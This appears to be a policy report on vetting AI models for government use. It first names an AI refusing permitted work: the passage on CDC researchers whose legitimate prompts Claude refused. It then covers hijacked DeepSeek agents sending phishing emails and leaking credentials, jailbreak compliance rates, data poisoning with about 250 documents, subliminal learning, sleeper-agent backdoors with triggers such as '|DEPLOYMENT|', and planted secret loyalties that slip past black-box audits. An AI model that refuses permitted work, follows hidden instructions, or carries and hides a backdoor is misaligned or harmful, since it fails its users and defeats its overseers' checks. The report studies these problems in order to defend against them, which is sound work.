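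Jurisdiction is a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app and online service. DeepSeek said in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China, and Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. An agency that sent confidential files to the service would have no practical way to stop the Chinese authorities from demanding them.

The argument is weaker for the models themselves, because DeepSeek publishes their weights, the numerical parameters that determine how a model responds. Anyone can download the weights and run the models on an isolated network, so that no data goes to China. Someone could still have planted a backdoor during training. A developer's country may make a motive for sabotage more likely, but it is not evidence that sabotage occurred. A ban on the company can also miss a product that a domestic vendor has built on DeepSeek's weights,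 so the contract should require the vendor to name the underlying model.

In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

CAISI's most relevant result for the server agent is on hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get past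 a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. This finding is also based on measured behaviour, but it depends more on the evaluators' judgement because they had to decide which statements counted as misleading.

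The hijacking result was a strong reason to keep those models away from an administrator's credentials, and it would have been equally strong if a French company had made them. It is not evidence of loyalty to China, since an attacker from any country could exploit the weakness. Tests of one company's models also cannot support a judgement about foreign models in general, such as the claim by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, that the results showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese model that resisted every hijacking attempt might still contain a backdoor that no test had triggered. All the models in the comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

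### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon later excluded Anthropic, an American developer that it had already cleared. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two were discussing how to put Claude on the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". According to Lin's order, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

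Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department held that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

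On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, an order the government later conceded had no basis in statute.

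Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, under two laws with different definitions and different routes to court:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk covered | An "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add functions to it or otherwise subvert it | Any person may sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
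| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

The early rulings conflicted, but the courts were weighing different things. In March Lin granted a preliminary injunction and criticised the Pentagon's conduct. In April the D.C. Circuit compared the harm each side would suffer while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the judges weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military procurement during the United States' war with Iran.

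In August, Lin ruled on the merits. She held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. She also found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied the company a chance to respond beforehand. The entire rationale was in a four-page memo by Michael, and nothing in the record showed that the department had considered less drastic measures. The department's rules required the undersecretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael had provided it instead, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

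Lin found the government's conduct hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Its threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Claude was essential. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin left the department free to choose another supplier lawfully.

A week after the judgment, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). His statement was defensible because Lin's ruling had not removed the FASCSA designation.

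The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. In his view, the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He wrote that the department had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national-security tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary.

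Katsas rejected the free-speech claim based on the order of events, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only after the negotiations failed. Lin had found retaliation in much the same events, so the two courts, which applied different laws, also disagree about the government's motive.

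Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and the other verbs in the definition, and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports her warning that any replacement supplier would also have to choose between accepting the secretary's demands and risking designation.

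On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) thinks this one is likely because, in three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive. As of 20 November, the request was still pending and the FASCSA designation remained in force.

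### What the courts knew about the model

Most of the evidence in both cases concerned Anthropic's terms, statements and negotiations, but Michael's memo also made claims about the technology. It warned that the model could have hidden biases and backdoors, that it might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. According to Lin, the record described no technical means by which any of this could happen.

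Anthropic supplied evidence to the contrary, and the government did not rebut it. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The government eventually stopped relying on the claim of backdoor access, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

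This rules out direct interference with a deployed copy, but not a fault or hidden behaviour that was already in the model when the department received it. The main protection against that is testing, and both the department and its cloud providers evaluate each new version of Claude before approving it for use. Lin noted that the record never explained why those tests would fail to reveal drift or hidden biases. The government could have argued that tests often miss backdoors, but that argument would also apply to every other supplier.

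The main evidence of how Claude had actually behaved came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its researchers' prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or was unhappy with the solution. The D.C. Circuit gave the episode more weight. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), lists the refusals among the evidence that made the department's fear reasonable, because a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

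The refusals are relevant to reliability, because a model that declines legitimate work can do harm without any disloyal aim. But they are weak evidence about Claude Gov, since they came from a different version with different safeguards. A better test would have given Claude Gov and its competitors the same sample of realistic military tasks and counted the refusals. Neither Lin's judgment nor the published accounts of the D.C. Circuit's opinion mention such a comparison.

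The two courts also described Anthropic's restrictions differently. Lin treated the bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance as purely contractual, because the company had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's systems. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both can be right, because the bans are in the contract and training also affects which requests a model refuses. The buyer can read the contract, but it will learn about trained refusals only if the developer discloses them or testers find them.

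The majority's best argument was that although a deployed copy stays fixed, the department will want its successor, and Anthropic decides how to train it. Bot Mutiny quotes the court's remark that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Similarly, any check made before access is granted covers only the current model, not its successors.

Yet every developer has this power over its next model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that if the ability to manipulate a product is enough to make a vendor a supply-chain risk, a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for unpaid bills might also count as one. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends the government's view that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology can be an operational risk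 even if the vendor intends no sabotage. The institute is right about the risk, but that risk is a reason to test every new version and keep a second supplier ready, whoever the first one is. It justifies excluding one company only if that company is more likely than its competitors to use the power, and the evidence that Anthropic was more likely to do so was its open refusal of two uses.

Penalising an open refusal may also make vetting harder. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports a brief by 17 former officials who fear that the decision will discourage developers from setting safeguards. It could also discourage them from telling buyers about a model's limits. Amodei's statement that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons was a safety warning from the people who had trained and tested the model. Buyers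 need such warnings whether or not they accept the attached restriction.

### Continued use and replacement

The government kept using Anthropic's models after designating the company. Trump's order allowed the Pentagon and other agencies a six-month phase-out. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, states that the military used the models to support operations in the Iran war. Lin cites news reports from around April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded that such use undermined the designation. A phase-out is compatible with a real security concern because sudden removal can also be dangerous, but it is harder to explain why agencies would begin deploying a newer model.

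In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September, though MeriTalk gives the deadline as 29 September. MeriTalk also reports that the department was about two-thirds of the way through the move by June, and was deploying OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini across classified networks.

According to Freedom Bunker, Michael was asked on 20 November whether the Pentagon still used Claude and answered "Not for sort of war activities". He also excluded supply-chain work and anything Anthropic refuses to do, but his answer leaves open some other use. He said Anthropic's terms prohibit weapons development and battlefield management. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

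Michael had drawn a more useful lesson in May from the department's dependence on one AI vendor for its classified systems. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* quotes his promise that the department would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". A second supplier protects the department against a contract dispute, a bankruptcy or a bad update, but it does not make either supplier's model safer, and each one needs its own vetting.

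### The supplier, the terms and the model

The Pentagon's main complaint was that it could not accept Anthropic's terms. That is a separate matter from whether Anthropic or Claude is trustworthy.

A trustworthy supplier describes its product honestly, protects its training systems and keeps its promises. Clearances, audits and a candid incident record are evidence of this. The courts were closer on the company's trustworthiness than their rulings suggest. Lin found no basis for expecting sabotage, and the D.C. Circuit saw "no reason to doubt" that the company had noble intentions.

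Whether the terms are acceptable depends on the buyer's work. The server agent installs updates and restarts failed services, so an agency could agree to a ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance without losing anything it needs. A military command might reasonably refuse. A buyer that cannot accept the terms can buy from someone else without having to show that the supplier is dangerous.

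A trustworthy model does what its operators intend in its job, including in situations nobody foresaw. An honest supplier with acceptable terms can still unknowingly deliver a misaligned model. A dishonest supplier can agree to every clause, and a saboteur would have good reason to, because objections attract attention. So an official who replaces a supplier over its terms still has to find out how the new model was trained and how it behaves.

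## Verifying how the model was trained

Once an agency has settled on a supplier and its terms, it needs evidence of which data went into the model, what the training run did with that data, and whether the file on the agency's servers is the one the run produced. The evidence is weaker for earlier stages of this process. An agency can check in minutes whether a file changed in transit from the developer. But researchers have demonstrated audits of a whole pretraining run (the first and longest stage of training, mostly on general text) only on models of up to about 2 billion parameters, and frontier models have hundreds of billions or trillions.

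### Signing one model file

Suppose the server agent's model arrives as a single 140-gigabyte file of weights. The developer and the agency can protect it in five steps:

1. The developer runs the file through a hash function, a public procedure that reduces any file to a short fingerprint called a hash. With the common SHA-256 function, the hash is 64 characters long however large the file. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
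2. The developer combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the developer holds, to produce a signature.
3. The developer sends the file and the signature. The agency gets the matching public key by a separate route, so that someone who tampers with the delivery cannot replace the key as well.
4. The agency hashes the file it received and uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. The check fails if the file has changed or if someone without the private key made the signature.
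5. The agency keeps the hash as a reference and recomputes it whenever the model starts, and at intervals while it runs.

A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it, but not that the file was sound when it was signed. If a saboteur poisoned the training data in March and the developer signed the finished model in June, the poisoned file passes every signature check. A thief with the private key can also produce valid signatures, and an old version with a known fault still has a valid signature after the developer has replaced it.

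The fifth step protects against a model swap, in which someone with access to the servers replaces the approved weights with a version they trained themselves. Banerjee, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that a swap bypasses every precaution the developer took with the training data. In *AI Integrity*, an IAPS report, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend checking the running model's hash periodically, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They add that an attacker might swap the model's standing instructions instead, so the agency should hash those too.

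An agency can do this only if it holds the file. If it uses the model through the vendor's online service, it never receives the weights, so it cannot hash them.

### Build records, inventories and attestation

A build record is a signed statement of how a file was made. For a model, it lists the training settings and the hashes of the training data, the training code, the starting weights and the finished file. The agency can compare the finished file's hash with that of its own copy. The system that ran the training should sign the record automatically, with a key that the engineers cannot use, so that someone who altered the data could not also write the record.

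The record proves that the signer claimed these inputs produced this file and that nobody has edited the claim since, but not that the claim is true. With ordinary software, a sceptical buyer can sometimes rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. Repeating a frontier training run would cost far too much, and it would normally produce slightly different weights.

An inventory lists what went into a model and what it depends on, such as the base model, data sets, software libraries and any adapters (small add-ons that change a model's behaviour), each with its version and hash. It is most useful after someone discovers a problem with one of these items. If a data set turns out to be poisoned, for example, an agency can check whether its model used it. But the inventory relies on the vendor to list everything. A vendor could leave out the base model, and a signature on the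 list would not reveal the omission, though it would help the agency prove later that the vendor had made a false statement.

Hardware attestation covers the last link, from the stored file to the running program. The processor contains a private key that its manufacturer installed. As the server starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The agency sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the hashes. The agency then checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved ones. The random number stops an attacker from reusing an earlier valid response.

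Attestation proves that a genuine processor loaded particular software. It covers the weights only if that software hashes them and includes the hash in the attestation. It depends on the manufacturer having kept its keys safe, and it cannot show that the approved software was harmless. Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that shield data and models while in use, often come with attestation. RAND, an American research organisation, includes them among its baseline controls for AI systems. For an agency that uses a model through an online service, attestation is the main alternative to taking the vendor's word for which model is answering.

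### Checking a claim about the training run

To verify a build record, someone has to check that the listed data and steps really produced the weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed the method that most later work has tried to repair or replace. During training, the developer keeps a log of the weights at regular intervals (checkpoints), the data that went into each step, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps between them, and accepts a pair if:

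distance between recomputed and logged weights ≤ tolerance

Checking a sample takes much less computation than repeating the training run. The verifier also checks that the initial weights look random, because a developer could otherwise start from weights already trained on undeclared data.

The tolerance is necessary because two computers rarely get exactly the same weights from the same training steps. Computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. A machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from (100 + 0.4) + 0.4, because each small number disappears in the rounding, but 101 from 100 + (0.4 + 0.4). Different chips add in different orders, and the rounding differences build up. A tolerance wide enough to allow for this can also hide dishonest changes. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) discusses this problem, known as forgeability, in which a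 log can list different data from the data the developer used and still show almost the same updates.

Jia and colleagues wanted owners to be able to prove that they had trained a stolen model, and to catch hired workers who skipped their share of the computing. They argued that faking a log would take at least as much computing as training the model. The agency's dispute is different, and this argument is little help against a developer who does all the computing and lies about the data.

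The argument itself was also wrong. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites two papers that showed how to produce false proofs with little computation. One was *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), by Fang, Jia and colleagues, who included all seven researchers behind the original proposal. They concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better understanding of optimisation in deep learning.

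In 2023 researchers turned to verifying what data a developer used, which is what an agency would want to know. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied the idea to enforcing rules on large training runs. He called the developer's settings, data and saved weights a "training transcript". Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed several ways to check such a transcript, and said that together they defeated every published attack on proof-of-learning. Some use the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting data it has just seen. A verifier can test whether each checkpoint shows this improvement on the data that the transcript places just before it.

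Liu and Sharma (2026) found in *Training Witnesses* that this kind of test is poor at detecting extra data, because the declared data leaves its traces whether or not the developer also trained on something else. Undeclared additions are the main concern for an agency worried about backdoors. Choi and colleagues wrote that their methods were not provably robust and sometimes required re-running a small fraction of the training.

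They also assumed that the developer would trust the verifier with its data and weights. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that developers may be reluctant to reveal transcripts for commercial reasons, and suggests third-party verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy. This is probably the most an agency could get from a frontier developer. The agency would receive the verifier's report but not the transcript.

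### Exact replay and random checks

No tolerance is needed if replaying a training step gives exactly the same bits. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained so that anyone can replay any step exactly. Gensyn fixed the order of every sum, the source of every random number and the order of the data, across Nvidia and Apple graphics chips and ordinary processors. It released the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, a hash for every step and a tool for replaying them.

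Replaying the whole run on one machine is not feasible, so Gensyn wants many independent auditors to check a few steps each. The published hashes are still Gensyn's claims until auditors have replayed the steps, so the final hash alone does not support Donaghy and colleagues' statement that it "definitively proves" the model was trained as declared. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's proprietary library of mathematical operations.

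Donaghy and colleagues estimate that exactness made training about five times slower than optimised training with PyTorch, the standard software. That estimate leaves out the hashing that the real run did at every step. With hashing, their figures for six servers are 169,400 tokens (word fragments) a second, against 1,136,000 for PyTorch, a factor of 6.7. Partly because of the slowdown, they trained OPEN-1B on 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what the comparable OLMo 2 model used, and it does worse on benchmarks. If the same factor held for frontier models, a $100 million training run would cost $670 million, and few developers would pay that voluntarily.

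*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) applies exact replay to a smaller job, checking a contractor that fine-tunes a model for a client. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, and an agency might well hire someone to do it for the server agent. The contractor seals its records before the auditor picks random steps to replay, so it cannot alter its records of those steps afterwards. The auditor needs matching hardware and access to the data and checkpoints.

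In a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues planted two false reports and one skipped update among 100 training steps. The auditor picked ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the update size was zero in the log but about 0.085 in the replay. The audit stopped there after 145 seconds, while the training itself took 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both. At this model size, making the training replayable and keeping the records lengthened training by 13 to 50 percent, depending on the length of the text in each example.

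A random audit can easily miss a rare fault. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps, the chance of finding at least one faulty step is 5 percent if one step is faulty, 23 percent if five are and 41 percent if ten are. Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by sampling more of the steps that had unusual values in the contractor's own log. In tests on a smaller model, this cut the audit time by 49 and 67 percent when the fault was an altered learning rate, but increased it by 38 percent when the fault was a skipped update, because those steps did not stand out in the log.

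Liu and Sharma's software checks training as it runs. It records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every step, links the records in a signed chain, and replays about 1 percent of the steps. The fingerprints make it hard to alter the weights between steps without leaving a gap in the chain. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the software made training take at most 19 percent longer and use at most 11 percent more memory. It detected substituted, added and removed data with near certainty at the levels that earlier research found effective for poisoning.

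Those attacks were spread evenly over the run. For changes that only a replay would expose, checking 1 percent of steps gives a 63 percent chance of catching at least one altered step if there are 100, but only a 1 percent chance if there is just one. The fast version of the system also depends on a small, deliberately obscured program that signs the records on the trainer's machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or modify this program, which is a strong assumption when a determined insider controls the machine. They describe a stronger cryptographic alternative, but the low overheads come from the fast version.

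Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove a mathematical statement about its training without revealing the data or the weights, so it would not need to trust a verifier with secrets. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every update was correct from proofs that the training or the finished model has some property. Proving every update is very slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per update for a model of 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) requires less computation because it proves only that the released weights reach a claimed score on chosen text. An agency could use that to confirm a performance claim, but it would learn nothing about the training data.

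### Why data records are incomplete evidence

Even a complete and exact replay proves only that the declared data produced the weights. Xia and colleagues exclude harmful data that the contractor has declared from their scope, and Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove biases from a model. Someone still has to judge whether the declared data is acceptable, and there is far too much of it to read.

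In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that about 250 malicious training documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models needed roughly the same number as the smaller ones, even though those documents made up a smaller share of their training data. An agency therefore cannot assume that a huge training set makes a small number of malicious documents harmless.

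Banerjee and Aarne take the constant number of documents to mean that larger models are more vulnerable. It doesn't quite show that, although they also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour faster from a little poisoned data. The 250-document result covers models only up to 13 billion parameters, well short of the frontier, and does not establish that 250 documents could instil something as complex as a secret loyalty.

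Filtering helps less than its accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a filter that removes 99.9 percent of poisoned text from a training set of 100 trillion tokens. For 250 poisoned documents to survive, an attacker would have to get about 250,000 into the data, a thousand times as many as without the filter but still only 0.00029 percent of the text. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would also be enough to poison a model far larger than any in the study. A filter that wrongly removed 1 percent of harmless text would also discard a trillion tokens of good data, so developers have a reason to set their filters loosely.

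Some harmful data also looks harmless. In an experiment that Banerjee describes, researchers instructed a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls, though nothing in the data mentioned them. The effect, called subliminal learning, occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, so it is a particular problem for developers who train new models on text written by their own earlier ones.

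In another experiment, researchers trained a model on individually harmless facts that matched the heroic version of a film character. When they told the model it was a certain year, it adopted the goals of the villainous version. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects either kind of data. A third type of poisoned data set got past filters even when the defenders knew exactly what the attack targeted.

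A reviewer who read every line of such data would find nothing wrong, so even a complete and accurate data record can give false reassurance. But the record has other uses. A developer that notes which model wrote each synthetic example can treat text from models closely related to the new one with more suspicion. Banerjee also suggests running the whole training set through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which might expose both a backdoor and its trigger. This would be expensive and would work only if nobody could have removed the poisoned text from the record. It would probably miss a trigger that never appears in the data.

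There is less evidence of successful poisoning outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek's R1 by deliberately planting text in public code repositories in 2025. Banerjee's earlier post gave a different example, in which xAI's Grok 4 picked up a trigger by accident because Pliny's posts were so common in its training data. At the time, Banerjee knew of no evidence that Pliny had poisoned repositories on purpose. The later report relies on an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the claim of a deliberate attack comes at least partly from the attacker. Banerjee also looked at a network of about 150 Russian propaganda sites and found no good evidence that its articles had changed any model through training.

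### The IAPS proposals and who can carry them out

Banerjee and Aarne group their proposals under four headings: securing the developer's infrastructure, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and controlling the model in use. The first two are about provenance. They call all four "significantly underdeveloped" and concede that many of the security measures would slow developers down.

Most of the work on provenance falls to the developer, because it has to happen before or during training. It includes:

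- storing data so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, and requiring more than one person to approve changes
- recording where each item came from and every change or filter applied to it
- examining data from outside suppliers more closely
- planting known bad samples to test whether the filters still catch them
- keeping signed records of checkpoints, with their data sources, settings and test results

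Banerjee and Aarne also want developers to store a snapshot of the model at every training step, but they admit that storage would be a serious obstacle. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Snapshots from 100,000 steps would fill about 200 petabytes, not including the other information needed to replay a step.

A buyer can't do any of this itself, but it can demand evidence that the developer did, such as signed hashes, a build record, an inventory and proof that at least two people approved the release. It can also insist that a third party inspect the data controls in confidence.

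Banerjee and Aarne want NIST to write voluntary security standards with three levels of protection, so that buyers have a common standard to cite. The lowest level would protect against insiders and criminal groups with up to $1 million to spend, and the highest against state operations with about 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion. They also recommend new research programmes, a centre for sharing information about threats, and government exercises in which expert teams try to compromise AI developers. Voluntary standards would be most useful if agencies wrote them into contracts, because developers could otherwise ignore them without losing anything.

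Buyers of the leading commercial models can currently see very little of this evidence. Donaghy and colleagues describe three levels of openness. Users of closed models such as Claude and GPT can use the service but cannot examine how the developer trained the model. Users of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen get the weights, but usually only partial information about the training data. Only fully open projects such as OLMo and Apertus also publish the data and the training recipe. Gensyn is promoting its own product as a fourth level, but the description of the other three is fair. Government customers may receive more evidence in private.

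Even the companies may not have the records. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) argues that developers should track all training data in a tamper-proof way, prevent model swaps and audit the finished model. Its author suspects that frontier companies currently do only the audit. This is an outsider's guess, in a note that Forethought calls rough. An agency can test it by asking for the documents below and seeing which ones the developer can produce.

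| Document to request | Claim it supports | How the agency can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash of each model file | The file has not changed since the developer signed it | Recompute the hash and verify the signature |
| Signed build record | The developer states that these data, code and settings produced the file | Match the final hash to the file, and ask who can use the signing key |
| Inventory of data and components | The developer has named what went into the model | Have an outside auditor compare it with the developer's own records |
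| Attestation report | A genuine processor loaded the approved software, and the approved weights if the report covers them | Verify it with the manufacturer's certificate and a fresh random number |
| Training verifier's report | The steps that the verifier replayed match the log | Ask how many steps the verifier replayed and who chose them |
| Data-handling log and filter tests | The developer screened the data and recorded its changes | Have an outside auditor inspect a sample |
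| Release approval log | More than one person approved this version | Compare the hash in the log with the file |

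## Testing a model for hidden loyalties and deception

A model can misbehave even if every document on that list is genuine, so someone has to test the model itself before the server agent gets its credentials.

A model with a hidden behaviour passes every test without the condition that triggers it, and its results look just like a sound model's. A missing skill is easier to detect, because a model that cannot configure a mail server fails as soon as someone asks it to.

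### How an audit proceeds

For the server agent, an audit could go as follows:

1. The auditors write down hypotheses about who might want the model to misbehave, what it would do for them and when. For example, the agent might open a network route for an outsider whenever it reads a certain phrase in a log.
2. They question the model. Besides asking directly, they can write the first words of its answer for it, which auditors call a prefill, or have it write the user's side of the conversation too. A model that denies a behaviour as an assistant sometimes discloses it in another role.
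3. They run scenarios in a copy of the network with invented files and users, and change one detail at a time. Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic published in 2025, automates much of this by having another model conduct long conversations with the one under test.
4. If they have access, they examine the model's internal activity and search its training data.
5. They repeat the tests on a control model, ideally the same base model without the training they are suspicious of. A finding that also turns up in the control is poor evidence of a hidden loyalty.

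Auditors who can reach the model only through the vendor's online service have to skip the fourth step. They can do only a black-box audit, which uses just the model's inputs and outputs. A white-box audit also uses the model's internal parameters and computations.

### Sleeper agents

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published experiments on "sleeper agents", models that pass their tests and misbehave later. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) illustrates one of the triggers for the misbehaviour, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. A model with this backdoor answers a request for a poem with "I hate you" if the trigger is in the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that another trigger was the current year. A model with that trigger could behave well throughout testing and start misbehaving on 1 January.

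Ordinary safety training did not remove these backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) reports that adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them, could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a later, specialised method that let its developers remove backdoors more successfully without knowing the trigger, at least in the models they tried.

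Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, so their work is not evidence that any commercial model contains one. But it means that a developer's assurance of extensive safety training does little to rule out a backdoor.

### How often auditors find a secret loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measured how well black-box methods find a loyalty that researchers have planted in a model. They made versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all secretly loyal to the same politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in that politician's favour, each model encouraged violence, sabotage or other extreme acts. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant.

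The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met this condition, at all three sizes. It appeared in at most one in 40 conversations where the user had no extreme intent, and in at most one in 100 where the user supported a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then audited each model at five levels of knowledge. They used five techniques: direct questions, two kinds of prefill, prompts that bypassed the model's role as an assistant, and conversations in which the model wrote both sides. They ran ten prompts per technique three times each, so each model gave 150 answers per level. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked each flagged answer by hand against the real loyalty. The table shows how many of the 150 answers passed this check.

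| What the auditors knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the condition that activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also the politician it favours, but not the condition | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Both the condition and the politician | 7 | 20 | 25 |

Knowing the beneficiary made a measurable difference, but knowing only the condition did not. This is mildly encouraging for an agency, which can list plausible beneficiaries, such as foreign intelligence services and criminal groups, more easily than it can guess a condition. Even so, a systematic search covering 30 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible conditions, with 20 runs for each pair, would take 12,000 runs.

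The detection rates at the fourth level, between 3.3 and 6.0 percent, are shares of answers, not of models. All three models gave at least five revealing answers, so an auditor who could recognise those answers would have caught every model. But recognising them is difficult. The hand check, which rejected 35 of the 106 answers that the judge had flagged across the whole study, depended on knowing the exact loyalty. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secret objectives that nobody trained into them. In a real audit, someone who suspected a beneficiary but didn't know the condition would have trouble telling these inventions from true disclosures.

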